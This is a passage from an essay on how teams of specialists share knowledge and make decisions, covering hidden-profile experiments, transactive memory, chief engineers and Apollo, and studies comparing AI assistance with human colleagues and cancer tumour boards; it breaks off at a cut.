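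Stasser and Titus had warned the students that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know more, but discussion didn't help much. In the groups where the facts everyone knew favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after. The students also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, most of which they had all read beforehand.

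One possible excuse is that the students disagreed about what makes a good president, or didn't care. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) removed both excuses by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying people for the right choice. The groups still did worse than guessing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found, as *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports, that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. (Researchers have since tried hidden profiles on language models too.)

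The experimenters deliberately made this test hard by arranging the facts so that the ones everyone had were misleading. The results don't show how often that happens in real projects. When the facts everyone has point the right way, a team can pool very little and still choose well. The students also couldn't tell which of their facts were private, whereas an optics engineer usually knows that nobody else in the room understands lenses.

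### Why the private facts stay private

Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose that everyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all three engineers know then has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of coming up, but a private fact has only a 30% chance. Each engineer's two colleagues have four private reasons for the antenna between them, and the engineer will hear 1.2 of those on average. The engineer then knows 4.2 reasons for the antenna and 4 for the amplifier, which is nearly a tie. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, so the team would probably choose the amplifier.

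*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies of almost 4,800 groups and found the same bias, with groups spending much more of their time on facts that everyone already knew. Sharing private facts had a correlation of 0.50 with performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.32 for talking openly in general. The correlation with objective measures of performance, such as profits, was weaker, at 0.21, and only eight studies had such measures.

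Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that people shared more when they resembled each other, and when more of them could have found the answer alone. Specialists on a team differ from each other, and few of them could find the answer alone, so they may share the least even though they have the most to gain from it.

A single mind doesn't have to pool information with others, so it should solve hidden profiles easily. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* by asking people to choose among three candidates for a professorship. They divided the facts into three overlapping lists and varied who saw them and when.

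| Who decided, and how | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One person with a single complete list | 87% of 15 people |
| One person with all three lists at once | 78% of 18 people |
| One person who read one list, stated a preference, then read the other two | 25% of 16 people |
| Three people with one list each, who then discussed it | 7% of 15 groups |

One person with all the facts usually did well, but not if they had already taken a side based on only some of them. Faulmüller and colleagues argue that people look harder for weaknesses in facts that contradict their preference, and so think less of those facts, without meaning to be unfair.

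The samples were small, and the difference between 25% and 7% could be chance. Faulmüller and colleagues wanted to judge how much of the groups' failure came from early preferences alone, so they imagined three people who each had a 25% chance of being right after reading everything. A majority vote would be correct 16% of the time. If one correct person could always persuade the other two, the group would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so even with perfect sharing and persuasion, 42% of groups would fail.

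A lone satellite designer doesn't have to share facts with anyone, but can still make a decision too soon. Facts about a real project arrive over months, and a designer who settles on the amplifier in March and learns about the heat in April is much like the people in the third row.

### Running a better discussion

One remedy is to collect the facts before asking anyone for a preference. The satellite's manager could ask each engineer to write down every consideration for and against both options, and then read out the combined list before the team discusses it. The experiments don't test this exact procedure, but Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more when someone structured the discussion, for example by telling members to go through all the information before deciding. Groups also shared more when members cooperated and when the task had a demonstrably correct answer.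 *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that just believing such an answer exists may make groups less likely to overlook private facts. These findings are encouraging for engineers because they can often settle an argument with a calculation.

Evidence on whether disagreement helps is mixed. Stasser and Titus expected that splitting the students between B and C would make them talk more thoroughly and discover A, but 12% of the divided groups chose A, compared with 24% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group that chose A happened to start with at least two members who already favoured it.

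In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested again whether disagreement helps, this time with 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started divided did better, even if nobody had begun with the right choice. Since this experiment was larger, disagreement probably does help, but a manager can't count on two engineers with different wrong answers to find the right one.

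It also helps if team members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were best at identifying the culprit when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when some members had clues that others lacked. Strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

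### Knowing who knows what

People who work together for a long time don't all need to know the same things. The radio engineer doesn't have to remember how lenses expand, only that the optics engineer knows. Psychologists call this arrangement *transactive memory*. Wegner compared it to a network of computers, each of which keeps a directory of what the others store. Group members have to keep their directories up to date, decide who will remember each new piece of information, and work out how to find it again.

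*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven areas, such as science, food and television, without talking. Then each person separately wrote down what they remembered, and the experimenters counted the items that at least one member of the pair had recalled.

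| | Couples | Pairs of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Pair divided the work however it liked | 31.4 items | 27.6 items |
| Experimenter told each person which areas to remember | 23.8 items | 30.1 items |

The couples remembered more than the strangers when left alone, although the difference was only just statistically significant. When the experimenter imposed a division, the couples' total fell by about a quarter, apparently because the new division interfered with the unspoken one they already had. A manager who reorganises an experienced team may do similar damage, at least until people learn the new arrangement.

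In the best-known experiment with working groups, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) trained people to assemble radios, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, everyone built a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained together stayed together, while the rest worked with people they hadn't trained with. The groups that had stayed together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Videotapes suggested that this was mainly because of transactive memory: members specialised in different steps, coordinated smoothly and trusted what the others said about the radio. Friendliness and motivation seemed to matter less. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later research in laboratories and workplaces has consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

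Transactive memory is one kind of *team cognition*, the broader term for how team members' knowledge fits together. Another kind is shared mental models, or common understandings of the task and the team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies and found that both kinds were related to performance, but transactive memory more strongly. So knowing who knows what may be more useful to specialists than thinking alike.

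*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of 107 studies, found a correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance, which corresponds to about 12% of the differences in performance. The correlation was stronger, at 0.41, in teams that depended heavily on people outside the team, as both halves of the satellite project did. Whether members had similar or different expertise made no meaningful difference, although the researchers had expected a stronger correlation in teams with different expertise. Most of this evidence is correlational, and success may also help a team learn who is good at what.

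### Navigation without a single navigator

In the radio experiment, one person could have learned the whole procedure. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins made a stronger claim in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), that a team and its tools can carry out a calculation that no member carries out alone.

Hutchins studied a navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, the team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the bridge sighted landmarks and read off their directions. Another sailor wrote the directions in a log, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The team could find the position even if the sailors at the sights didn't understand the chart and the plotter couldn't see the landmarks.

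On one approach to harbour, the ship's main compass failed, and two members of the team had to make several corrections to every reading by hand. At first they did the sums in different orders and got in each other's way. After a few dozen readings, they had settled into a stable way of dividing the arithmetic, which neither had planned.

Hutchins also described how airline pilots handle landing speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. Pilots look up the speeds once and set small markers around the edge of the airspeed dial. After that, they only have to compare the needle with the markers. Both pilots can check the same dial, and neither has to remember the numbers. An interface document does something similar for the satellite, as long as people keep it current.

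Hutchins describes closely how these teams operate but does not test whether they do better than one person. In open water, one sailor on the same ship did the whole job. The Navy used a team near land because positions were needed faster, so this is partly another case of parallel work. Sailors had also refined the procedure over generations. A team designing a new satellite has no such procedure for discovering that heat from the radio will blur the camera's images.

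### Collective intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and four colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a set of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single statistical factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. It predicted a group's performance on a further task better than the members' individual intelligence did. Groups with a high *c* tended to have members who were good at reading other people's emotions, and no one person dominated their conversations.

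If *c* is real, a manager could improve a team without adding knowledge, by choosing good listeners and making sure everyone speaks. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups in their experiments, and that taking turns to speak made no difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and found only weak support for a single factor.

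Eight samples with 857 groups now give a correlation of just 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks. That supports the critics, but the members' average IQ was an even weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.06 in the samples that measured it. Neither measure is much use for choosing a satellite team. The tasks in this research mostly need no specialist training, so the results can't show whether good listeners would make up for not having a heat engineer.

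### Disciplines, distance and institutions

Specialists from different fields often work in different buildings and for different employers. If a project that combines fields goes badly, it is easy to blame the differences between fields for problems caused by distance or separate employers. A single mind that knew all the fields would remove only the problems caused by differences between fields.

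Dougherty's work on "thought worlds" showed that, even inside one company, each department's way of thinking filtered out information that another considered important. The companies' routines made this worse by keeping the departments apart, for example by having each finish its part before the next one started.

*The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams* (Boudreau and Kaushik, 2024) provides stronger evidence on cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned people to teams. They placed 872 adults from fields such as engineering, business, design, law and nursing in 218 teams of four. Each team had three weeks to design a new information technology product online, and a panel of senior executives scored the results. Teams with a moderate mix of fields did better than teams whose fields were all alike or all different.

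The best teams had two members from one field and two from another, as long as both fields were relevant to the product. Having only one person from a field had no detectable effect. Boudreau and Kaushik think balanced teams coordinated better and got started faster. The make-up of the team explained almost 25% of the variation in performance. Pairs and subgroups accounted for 54% of that share, while diversity itself accounted for only about 6%.

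This suggests that a lone specialist may struggle to influence a team, and that a manager who can afford it should consider hiring two. But the result may not apply to the satellite. Any of the teams could submit a design without a lawyer or a nurse, but nobody can build a space camera without someone who understands optics. Three weeks is also too short for people to learn much about who knows what.

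Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler tried to separate the effect of combining fields from the effect of combining institutions in a 2005 study of 62 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more disciplines reported as many good results as those with fewer, but projects with more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results. Their later study of 491 projects also found worse coordination and fewer results in projects with more universities.

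The first finding doesn't prove that disciplines are easy to combine, because the researchers reported their own results and the foundation had presumably rejected the least promising combinations of fields. But the speed of Team-X, whose experts from many fields share a room and an employer, supports the same conclusion.

Adding a university to a project brings both distance and a second institution with its own budget, rules and priorities. Comparisons between online and face-to-face groups come closer to isolating the effect of distance. *Zooming in and Zoning out* compared classroom teams that worked on a hidden profile in person, over Zoom, and in person with face masks. The teams made worse decisions over Zoom, but the pandemic determined which teams met online, so they weren't randomly assigned. Earlier, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found no overall difference between groups that met face to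 face and groups that communicated by computer.

The effect of distance alone is therefore uncertain, and institutions probably caused much of the loss in the university projects. An AI system with broad knowledge could help the optics engineer understand the radio engineer, whether or not they work in the same room. It couldn't make two universities agree on a budget, and it would avoid that problem only if one of them handed it the whole job.

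### Beating the best member

A team can do better than its members even when they all know the same things. In groups where every student had read everything, 67% of students favoured the best candidate before discussion, but 83% of groups chose that candidate. Discussion can correct individual slips, apart from any benefit of having people who make different kinds of mistakes.

It can also drag the best member down. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues studied this in pairs of people who had to say which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When the two disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each person can see the target, a model that Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010 predicts that the pair's joint ability will be

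(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

If the two people score 10 and 8, the pair scores 12.7, which is better than either of them alone. If they score 10 and 3, the pair scores only 9.2, and the stronger person would have done better alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker person has about 41% of the stronger person's ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports the same pattern in real pairs, where people of similar ability gained from deciding together and people of very different ability lost.

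The model assumes that people tell each other how confident they are and that each accepts the other's confidence as accurate, so the pair can't allow for one person being a worse judge. On a question purely about lenses, the optics engineer is like the person who scores 10, and the other five engineers shouldn't get an equal vote. They need to know that optics is the relevant field, and a transactive memory would give them that knowledge.

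Few important decisions on the satellite are purely about lenses, however. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that to do better than any member could, a group has to both discuss and process its information thoroughly and without bias. That takes time, and is worthwhile only if someone knows something the others don't that might change the decision. If one engineer already knows everything relevant, the manager can let that engineer decide and ask the others to look for mistakes. No engineer was in that position in the choice between the antenna and the amplifier, because each knew only seven of the eleven reasons.

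## Putting one person in charge of the whole design

The three engineers choosing between the antenna and the amplifier each knew only some of the relevant facts. A chief engineer could question all three, combine what they knew and decide. That person would need to know only enough about lenses to ask the optics engineer useful questions and understand the answers. Many engineering projects already work this way, so they provide some evidence of how much one person can contribute when specialists still do most of the work.

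### Conceptual integrity

Brooks thought *conceptual integrity* was the most important consideration in system design. A system has it when all its parts reflect the same ideas and strike the same balance between competing aims. Brooks would leave out a good feature if it didn't fit. He admired the cathedral at Reims, where eight generations of builders kept to one plan, while most European cathedrals mix the styles of successive builders.

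Brooks judged a design by how much it can do compared with how much the user has to understand. By that standard he faulted both his own OS/360, whose designers cared mainly about functions, and a rival system whose designers cared mainly about simplicity. He concluded that a good design has to come from one mind, or from a very few minds that agree. But finishing a large system on time also takes many people.

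His first solution was to separate architecture from implementation. The architect decides everything the user sees, and the implementers decide how to make it work. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, so a child who can read a church clock can also read a wristwatch, whatever mechanism is inside. IBM built about nine models of its System/360 computer to a single architecture, with different internal workings.

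OS/360 went differently. The schedule allowed seven months for writing the specifications. The manager of architecture wanted ten months for his team of 10. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise have been idle, and he promised to finish on schedule. Brooks gave him the job, and it took ten months anyway. Brooks estimated that the resulting lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. (Nobody knows whether the 10 architects would have kept to their own schedule.)

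The same division would help less with the satellite. An architect could decide how sharp the pictures must be and how customers order them. But customers never see the antenna or the amplifier, so choosing them would fall to implementers in different fields, who would face the same problem they had without an architect. The satellite needs someone who also understands how its parts affect each other.

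### The surgical team

Brooks also wanted fewer designers among the implementers. He took up Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers into teams of ten, modelled on surgical teams. The "surgeon" designs and writes the program. A copilot knows all the code, discusses the design and serves as a backup in case something happens to the surgeon. The other eight keep records, build tools, prepare tests, edit documentation, advise on the programming language and deal with administration.

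When two programmers split a job in the usual way, each is responsible for half, and they have to negotiate over things like whose share of the memory to use. The surgeon and copilot both know the whole program, and the surgeon settles any disagreement. Brooks calculated that a 200-person project organized into surgical teams would have only 20 minds to coordinate. That cuts the number of possible pairs from 19,900 to 190, although a system architect would still have to keep the 20 pieces consistent.

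This arrangement suits a program that one excellent programmer can fully understand. Even with eight assistants, no surgeon could do the work of all six satellite engineers, because the specialties themselves are the hard part. The evidence was also thin. Brooks cites one small test, which had very good results. He was still "more convinced than ever" in 1995, according to Softpanorama, a website about computing. By then he had taught a software laboratory more than 20 times, and insisted that even teams of four students choose a manager and a separate architect.

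### Three kinds of chief engineer

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson ran the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft division. According to Lockheed Martin's *Kelly Johnson*, his team developed the P-80 jet fighter in less than six months during the Second World War and launched the U-2 spy plane nine months after receiving the contract. Under his rules, reproduced in FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*, the manager should have nearly complete control of the programme and report to a division president or higher. The project should use only 10–25% as many people as usual, and the military should keep its own project office small too. These rules mainly reduce waiting, because few people have to agree to a decision and the person who makes it is close at hand, so they would do little for an engineer who didn't understand aircraft.

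Toyota's chief engineers have much less formal authority. Each is responsible for a new car from the first concept to production, but most of the engineers who design the parts report to the heads of departments such as body or chassis engineering, so the chief engineer has to persuade them. In the satellite project, a chief engineer in this position would ask the radio engineer why a larger antenna wouldn't do, take the answer to the optics engineer, and keep a shared reserve of watts so that nobody needs to hide their own.

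Sergei Korolev, who led the design of the rockets that launched Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin, also depended on people he couldn't command. The engines, guidance, radio and launch equipment came from separate Soviet design bureaus. Korolev chaired a council of their chief designers, which settled technical disputes. This worked well until Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, fell out over which propellants to use in the N1 Moon rocket. Both men understood rockets extremely well, so the dispute didn't come from a failure to understand each other. Korolev had to turn to a bureau known for aircraft engines to supply the N1's engines.

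### Apollo's offices and procedures

The American Moon programme relied more on formal procedures. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile programme, brought in *configuration management*. Under this system, a written record defines the approved design, and nobody may change that design until a board has considered the effects on the other parts, the cost and the schedule. Most of the hundreds of thousands of people who worked on Apollo never had to know who else a change might affect, because the board was responsible for finding out.

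George Low took over management of the spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967. He chaired its change board, which included senior engineers, flight controllers, an astronaut representative and managers from the main contractors. Low later recalled that the board met 90 times in about two years and considered 1,697 changes (about 19 per meeting), approving 1,341 of them.

Low made the final decision himself, usually on the spot and in front of the people who disagreed. So Apollo still had integrators, but they weren't expected to notice every dependency or remember the whole design. The procedure involved the relevant specialists in the decision, gave people a chance to object before the change went ahead, and left a record for anyone who joined later.

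Apollo landed on the Moon and the N1 never reached orbit, but this is weak evidence about which way of organising is better, because the Americans had far more money and the Soviet programme never test-fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground.

### Strong and weak project leaders

Car companies allow a better comparison, because many of them design similar products at the same time. Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987), in *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, collected data on 29 projects at 20 companies in Japan, Europe and the United States. They divided the projects into three groups:

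- **Functional:** departments such as body engineering coordinate through their managers and rules, without a project manager.
- **Lightweight manager:** somebody coordinates the departments but has little status or influence over the car itself.
- **Heavyweight manager:** somebody with the rank of a major department head is responsible for every aspect of the car, works directly with its engineers and champions the overall concept.

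| | Projects | Engineering hours | Months from concept to market | Engineers involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | 6 | 6.9 million | 66 | 1,421 |
| **Lightweight manager** | 19 | 4.4 million | 53 | 573 |
| **Heavyweight manager** | 4 | 2.3 million | 46 | 333 |

These are averages, and the engineer counts come from only 22 of the projects. The hours include an estimate of the work each company avoided by using suppliers or existing parts.

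Some of the differences come from the cars. After Clark and colleagues adjusted for price, the number of body types and whether the car was one of Japan's tiny "micro-minis", projects with heavyweight managers still used 4.6 million fewer hours than functional ones. But most of the heavyweight projects were Japanese, and none of the functional ones were. Japanese companies also had capable suppliers and different ways of solving problems, which could explain part of the gap. Adjusting for a general Japanese advantage reduced it to 3.4 million hours, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in development time fell to 10.5 months, which could be due to chance.

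The study included only four heavyweight projects, so one unusual car could change the result a great deal. The companies also chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successful ones. The study measured how cheaply and quickly companies designed their cars, not how good the cars were, so it doesn't test Brooks's claim that one mind gives a design more integrity.

Heavyweight managers often led small teams in which each engineer had a broad job, so the savings may have come from the managers' strong control, from smaller teams with broader jobs, or from both. At one company a single engineer might design the whole door system, while another company had an engineer just for door locks. Projects with more engineers took longer and used more hours, even after Clark and colleagues allowed for differences between the cars.

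Later developments fit the idea that stronger leadership helps. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* reports that American and European carmakers had narrowed the gap by the early 1990s. They had strengthened their project management, but they had also copied Japanese ways of working with suppliers and begun doing more stages of work at the same time.

A strong leader can also make one project look efficient while raising costs elsewhere in the company. Michael Cusumano, who studied Japanese carmakers with Kentaro Nobeoka, told TCS, an information technology company, that heavyweight teams had become too self-contained. Each team looked efficient, but the teams shared too little, so developing a whole range of cars became expensive. If the satellite company had three projects, each with a forceful chief engineer, it might pay for three different radios.

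### Broad individuals and teams of specialists

A chief engineer has both authority and broad knowledge. Studies of comics, patents and scientific papers mostly leave out authority, so they can help show how valuable broad knowledge is on its own.

In *Superman or the Fantastic Four?*, Taylor and Greve (2006) used the market value of comic books to compare how well individuals and teams combined genres. As the journalist David Epstein described the results to Knowledge at Wharton, a creator who had worked in two of the 22 genres did worse than a team of three specialists with one genre each. Once a creator had worked in more than four genres, the individual did better than the team, and adding specialists couldn't make up the difference.

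Taylor and Greve's study is one of the few direct comparisons between an individual and a team, and it favours the individual only if that person's knowledge is very broad. But an engineer needs years to learn optics, far longer than the few months a comic-book writer needs to try a new genre. The study also found that knowledge of many genres made results more variable, with more hits and more flops, while long experience raised the average. A publisher can print a hundred comics and profit from the few that sell, but a customer buying one satellite would probably prefer the higher average.

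In *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?*, Melero and Palomeras studied 39,894 teams of American inventors in electronics between 1985 and 1999. They counted how many technical fields each team's members had together patented in before, and how many fields the average member had worked in. The two counts distinguish teams whose members have each worked in many fields from teams that combine specialists in different fields.

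Among teams covering the same number of fields, each extra field in the average member's background was associated with 2.4% more citations to the team's patent. With individual breadth held constant, the number of fields the team covered made no significant difference. Suppose two teams of three inventors both cover six fields. If each member of the first team knows two fields and each member of the second knows four, with a lot of overlap, the second team's patent should receive about 5% more citations.

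That's a modest advantage, and the two kinds of breadth are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects. Melero and Palomeras think generalists help mainly by improving communication and reducing conflict, because the originality of the inventions accounted for only about a tenth of the effect. But they didn't observe how the teams communicated. A later version, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (Melero and Palomeras, 2015), limits the claim to uncertain work, where there is no established way to combine the fields. For more predictable work, they expect the lack of specialists to matter more. Choosing between the antenna and the amplifier was uncertain in this sense, but sizing the radiator was not.

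Scientific papers show a similar pattern. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues classified more than two million scholars as "hedgehogs" if at least half of their papers were in one of 292 fields, and as "foxes" otherwise. They then compared all-fox and all-hedgehog interdisciplinary teams. Fox teams were 31% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% on the disruption index, which is meant to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work. If hedgehog teams did this 5% of the time, fox teams would do it about 6.5% of the time. As teams covered more fields, the use of unusual combinations of journals also rose faster in fox teams' papers.

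Risha and colleagues allowed for publication year, team size and career age, but foxes may work in fields where papers cite fewer sources, which could raise their disruption scores. Someone who divides their papers equally among three neighbouring branches of chemistry also counts as a fox in this study, so foxes aren't necessarily polymaths.

Risha and colleagues left out teams that mixed foxes with hedgehogs, such as a chief engineer with six specialists. In *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*, Teodoridis (2021) argues from her own studies that mixed teams produce the most new knowledge when a new technology arrives. Researchers who had published on more diverse topics were three times as likely to use such a technology in later work. For example, when hackers opened up Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor, generalists led the way in finding uses for it in fields from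 robotics to archaeology.

Unlike these studies, a field study of 39 research teams at one large technology company looked at whether the broad person was in charge. Teams with broad experience were more effective at innovation if their members readily shared what they knew and their leader also had broad experience. The finding comes from only one company, but it fits the case for putting the generalist at the centre of the team.

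### When one person isn't enough

Famous chief engineers are a biased sample. Cook's *Conceptual integrity* summarises a 2007 talk in which Brooks said that great products nearly always come from one or two minds. That could be true even if committees do just as well. Suppose 900 of 1,000 projects have a single lead designer, 100 have a committee, and 1% of each turn out great. Then nine of the ten great products will come from single designers. To recommend a single designer, we would also need to know how many projects of each kind failed.

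Johnson's success is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* reports that competitors found his methods difficult to copy, and quotes his complaint that people very seldom followed them. Perhaps the methods work but nobody else had the discipline to use them, or perhaps they worked only with Johnson in charge. An AI integrator would be easier to study, since researchers could give the same model a hundred projects and count how many went wrong. Until they do, a company's best demonstrations will be biased in much the same way as stories about great engineers.

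Overload is a more immediate problem. The sensor project's 41,500 change requests in eight years averaged about 20 per working day. A chief engineer who spent 15 minutes on each would need more than five hours a day for those alone. A fast AI could read them all, but like a busy person, it might still miss a dependency that its summary of the project left out.

Projects also come to depend on their integrator. Korolev died during an operation in January 1966, and the N1 failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972. His death can't explain everything that went wrong, but his successor had less influence with the other designers and the government. An AI integrator's general knowledge would survive the loss of one copy, but its knowledge of the project could be lost if nobody had saved the running record. The project would also depend on the company that supplies the model, which could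 change or withdraw it.

The hardest problem may be correcting the integrator's mistakes. Brooks's surgeon can overrule the copilot on everything. Apollo reached the Moon using a small lander that separated from the main craft in lunar orbit, but most of NASA's senior engineers initially preferred other plans. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, went over several managers' heads in 1961 to argue for this plan, and NASA adopted it the following year. If one dominant designer had been in charge and had preferred another plan, Houbolt might have had nobody to appeal to.

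An AI integrator would have no career or reputation to protect, which might make it easier to correct. But specialists may hesitate to challenge a system that seems expert in every field and can answer any objection fluently and at length. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check on the first if both had learned the same mistake.

In the car study, lightweight managers could coordinate but had little say over the car. An AI that only gives advice would be in much the same position, however much it knew. Clark and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of heavyweight managers' knowledge from the effect of their power to decide, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit a company would get from an AI that had no authority over the design.

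## Using an AI system in place of a missing specialist

Managers are more likely to need a substitute for one missing specialist than to hand a whole design to an AI. Suppose the satellite's heat engineer resigns and the company can't hire another for months. The structure engineer could ask a language model the heat questions instead. Nobody seems to have tested this on a spacecraft, but researchers have compared employees using AI with employees paired with a colleague from another department, and AI systems with panels of cancer specialists.

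### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, usually develops early product ideas in small teams that combine research and commercial staff. Senior managers said the two departments had different cultures and struggled to find time to meet. In a 2024 experiment with 791 of the company's professionals, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues tested whether AI could help (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2026).

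Each participant spent a day on a real problem from their business unit, such as finding an idea for a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Every pair had one research employee and one commercial employee, who met online. Expert judges scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

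| | Proposals | Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Share of solo proposals without AI that an average proposal would beat | Chance of a top-10% proposal | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone, no AI** | 154 | – | 50% | 5.8% | 381 |
| **Pair, no AI** | 115 | 0.24 | 59% | 9.5% | 412 |
| **Alone with AI** | 155 | 0.37 | 64% | 7.7% | 886 |
| **Pair with AI** | 126 | 0.39 | 65% | 15.0% | 925 |

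A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, in this case among people who worked alone without AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. The table's fourth column is based on the same assumption. In the judges' raw scores, the three gains were about 6%, 10% and 10%.

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half the working hours. Whether AI helped pairs is less clear. The gap of 0.15 between pairs with and without AI wasn't statistically significant. If AI made no difference to pairs, a gap at least that large would still appear about 24% of the time. Pairs with AI produced the most top-10% proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be chance.

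The results most relevant to a missing specialist are those for inexperienced staff, whose core job wasn't product development. Pairing two of them without AI added almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations), while giving one of them AI added 0.32. Pairs without AI gained about that much when at least one member had product development experience. The 0.02 figure is very uncertain because there were few inexperienced pairs.

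### Closing the gap between departments

The judges also scored how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones, much as Dougherty's "thought worlds" would predict. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Even pairs without AI tended to produce clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, probably because one member dominated, but pairs with AI did this less.

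Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so the departments may have sounded alike partly because the same model was writing for both. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the AI taught each department to think like the other. AI-assisted proposals also resembled each other more in content. Technical proposals scored no better or worse than commercial ones, so a more balanced proposal wasn't necessarily a better one. But the judges didn't find the AI-assisted ideas any less feasible, as they might have if commercial staff had been submitting technical nonsense.

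Dell'Acqua and colleagues roughly estimate how much of the AI's help replaced a colleague's. AI added 0.15 for pairs and 0.37 for individuals. If the 0.15 is help that even people with a colleague can use, it accounts for about 40% of the individual gain, and the other 60% came from the AI doing part of what a colleague would have done. But the 0.15 is so imprecise that the true share could be almost anything.

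Pairs without AI were better at choosing between their ideas. Everyone had to propose five and develop one. These pairs picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for the groups with AI (guessing would give 20%). The groups with AI may not have asked it to help them choose. They still developed better ideas, because the five they proposed were better.

AI more than doubled the length of the proposals, which might have impressed the judges. Among people without AI, longer proposals didn't score higher, so length probably isn't the main explanation. A larger limitation is that the work stopped at a proposal, so nobody had to build the product, find a flaw months later, and go back to the other department. The partners were also mostly strangers, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Four of the co-authors worked for Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard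 institute involved.

### AI against a panel of cancer specialists

Medicine is a harder test, because a wrong treatment plan can be dangerous. At many hospitals, surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists, pathologists and others meet regularly as a *tumour board* to discuss cancer patients and agree on what to do next. An AI given the same case has to cover all their fields.

The most favourable result comes from Split, in Croatia. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, gave GPT-5 the written reports for 100 lung cancer cases. A multidisciplinary board had decided half of the cases before the study and decided the rest during it, knowing that researchers would compare its decisions with an AI's. Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded the recommendations from 1 to 5,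 without labels showing which were GPT-5's. GPT-5 averaged 4.90 on the earlier cases and 4.79 on the later ones, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34. Each GPT-5 answer cost less than one US cent.

The comparison favors the model because the graders gave the board a single overall mark but marked the model separately on its advice about scans, tissue tests and treatment. The researchers averaged those three marks, and near-perfect marks for recommending tests raised the average. On the new cases, GPT-5 scored 4.46 for treatment and 4.50 for overall usefulness, both much closer than its average to the board's 4.34. The graders also often disagreed, giving the board the same grade in only 31% of cases before they discussed their marks. One was on average nearly a full point harsher than the other, which is more than the difference between the model and the board.

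GPT-5 scored 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness in three of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek, the other model in the study, did so in 16. One of these answers recommended an immunotherapy drug for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk to the blood vessels. A cancer doctor has a good chance of noticing that problem, but a structural engineer who relies on an AI because nobody in the company understands heat is much less likely to notice a similar mistake in its answer.

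Other studies with similar models found less impressive results:

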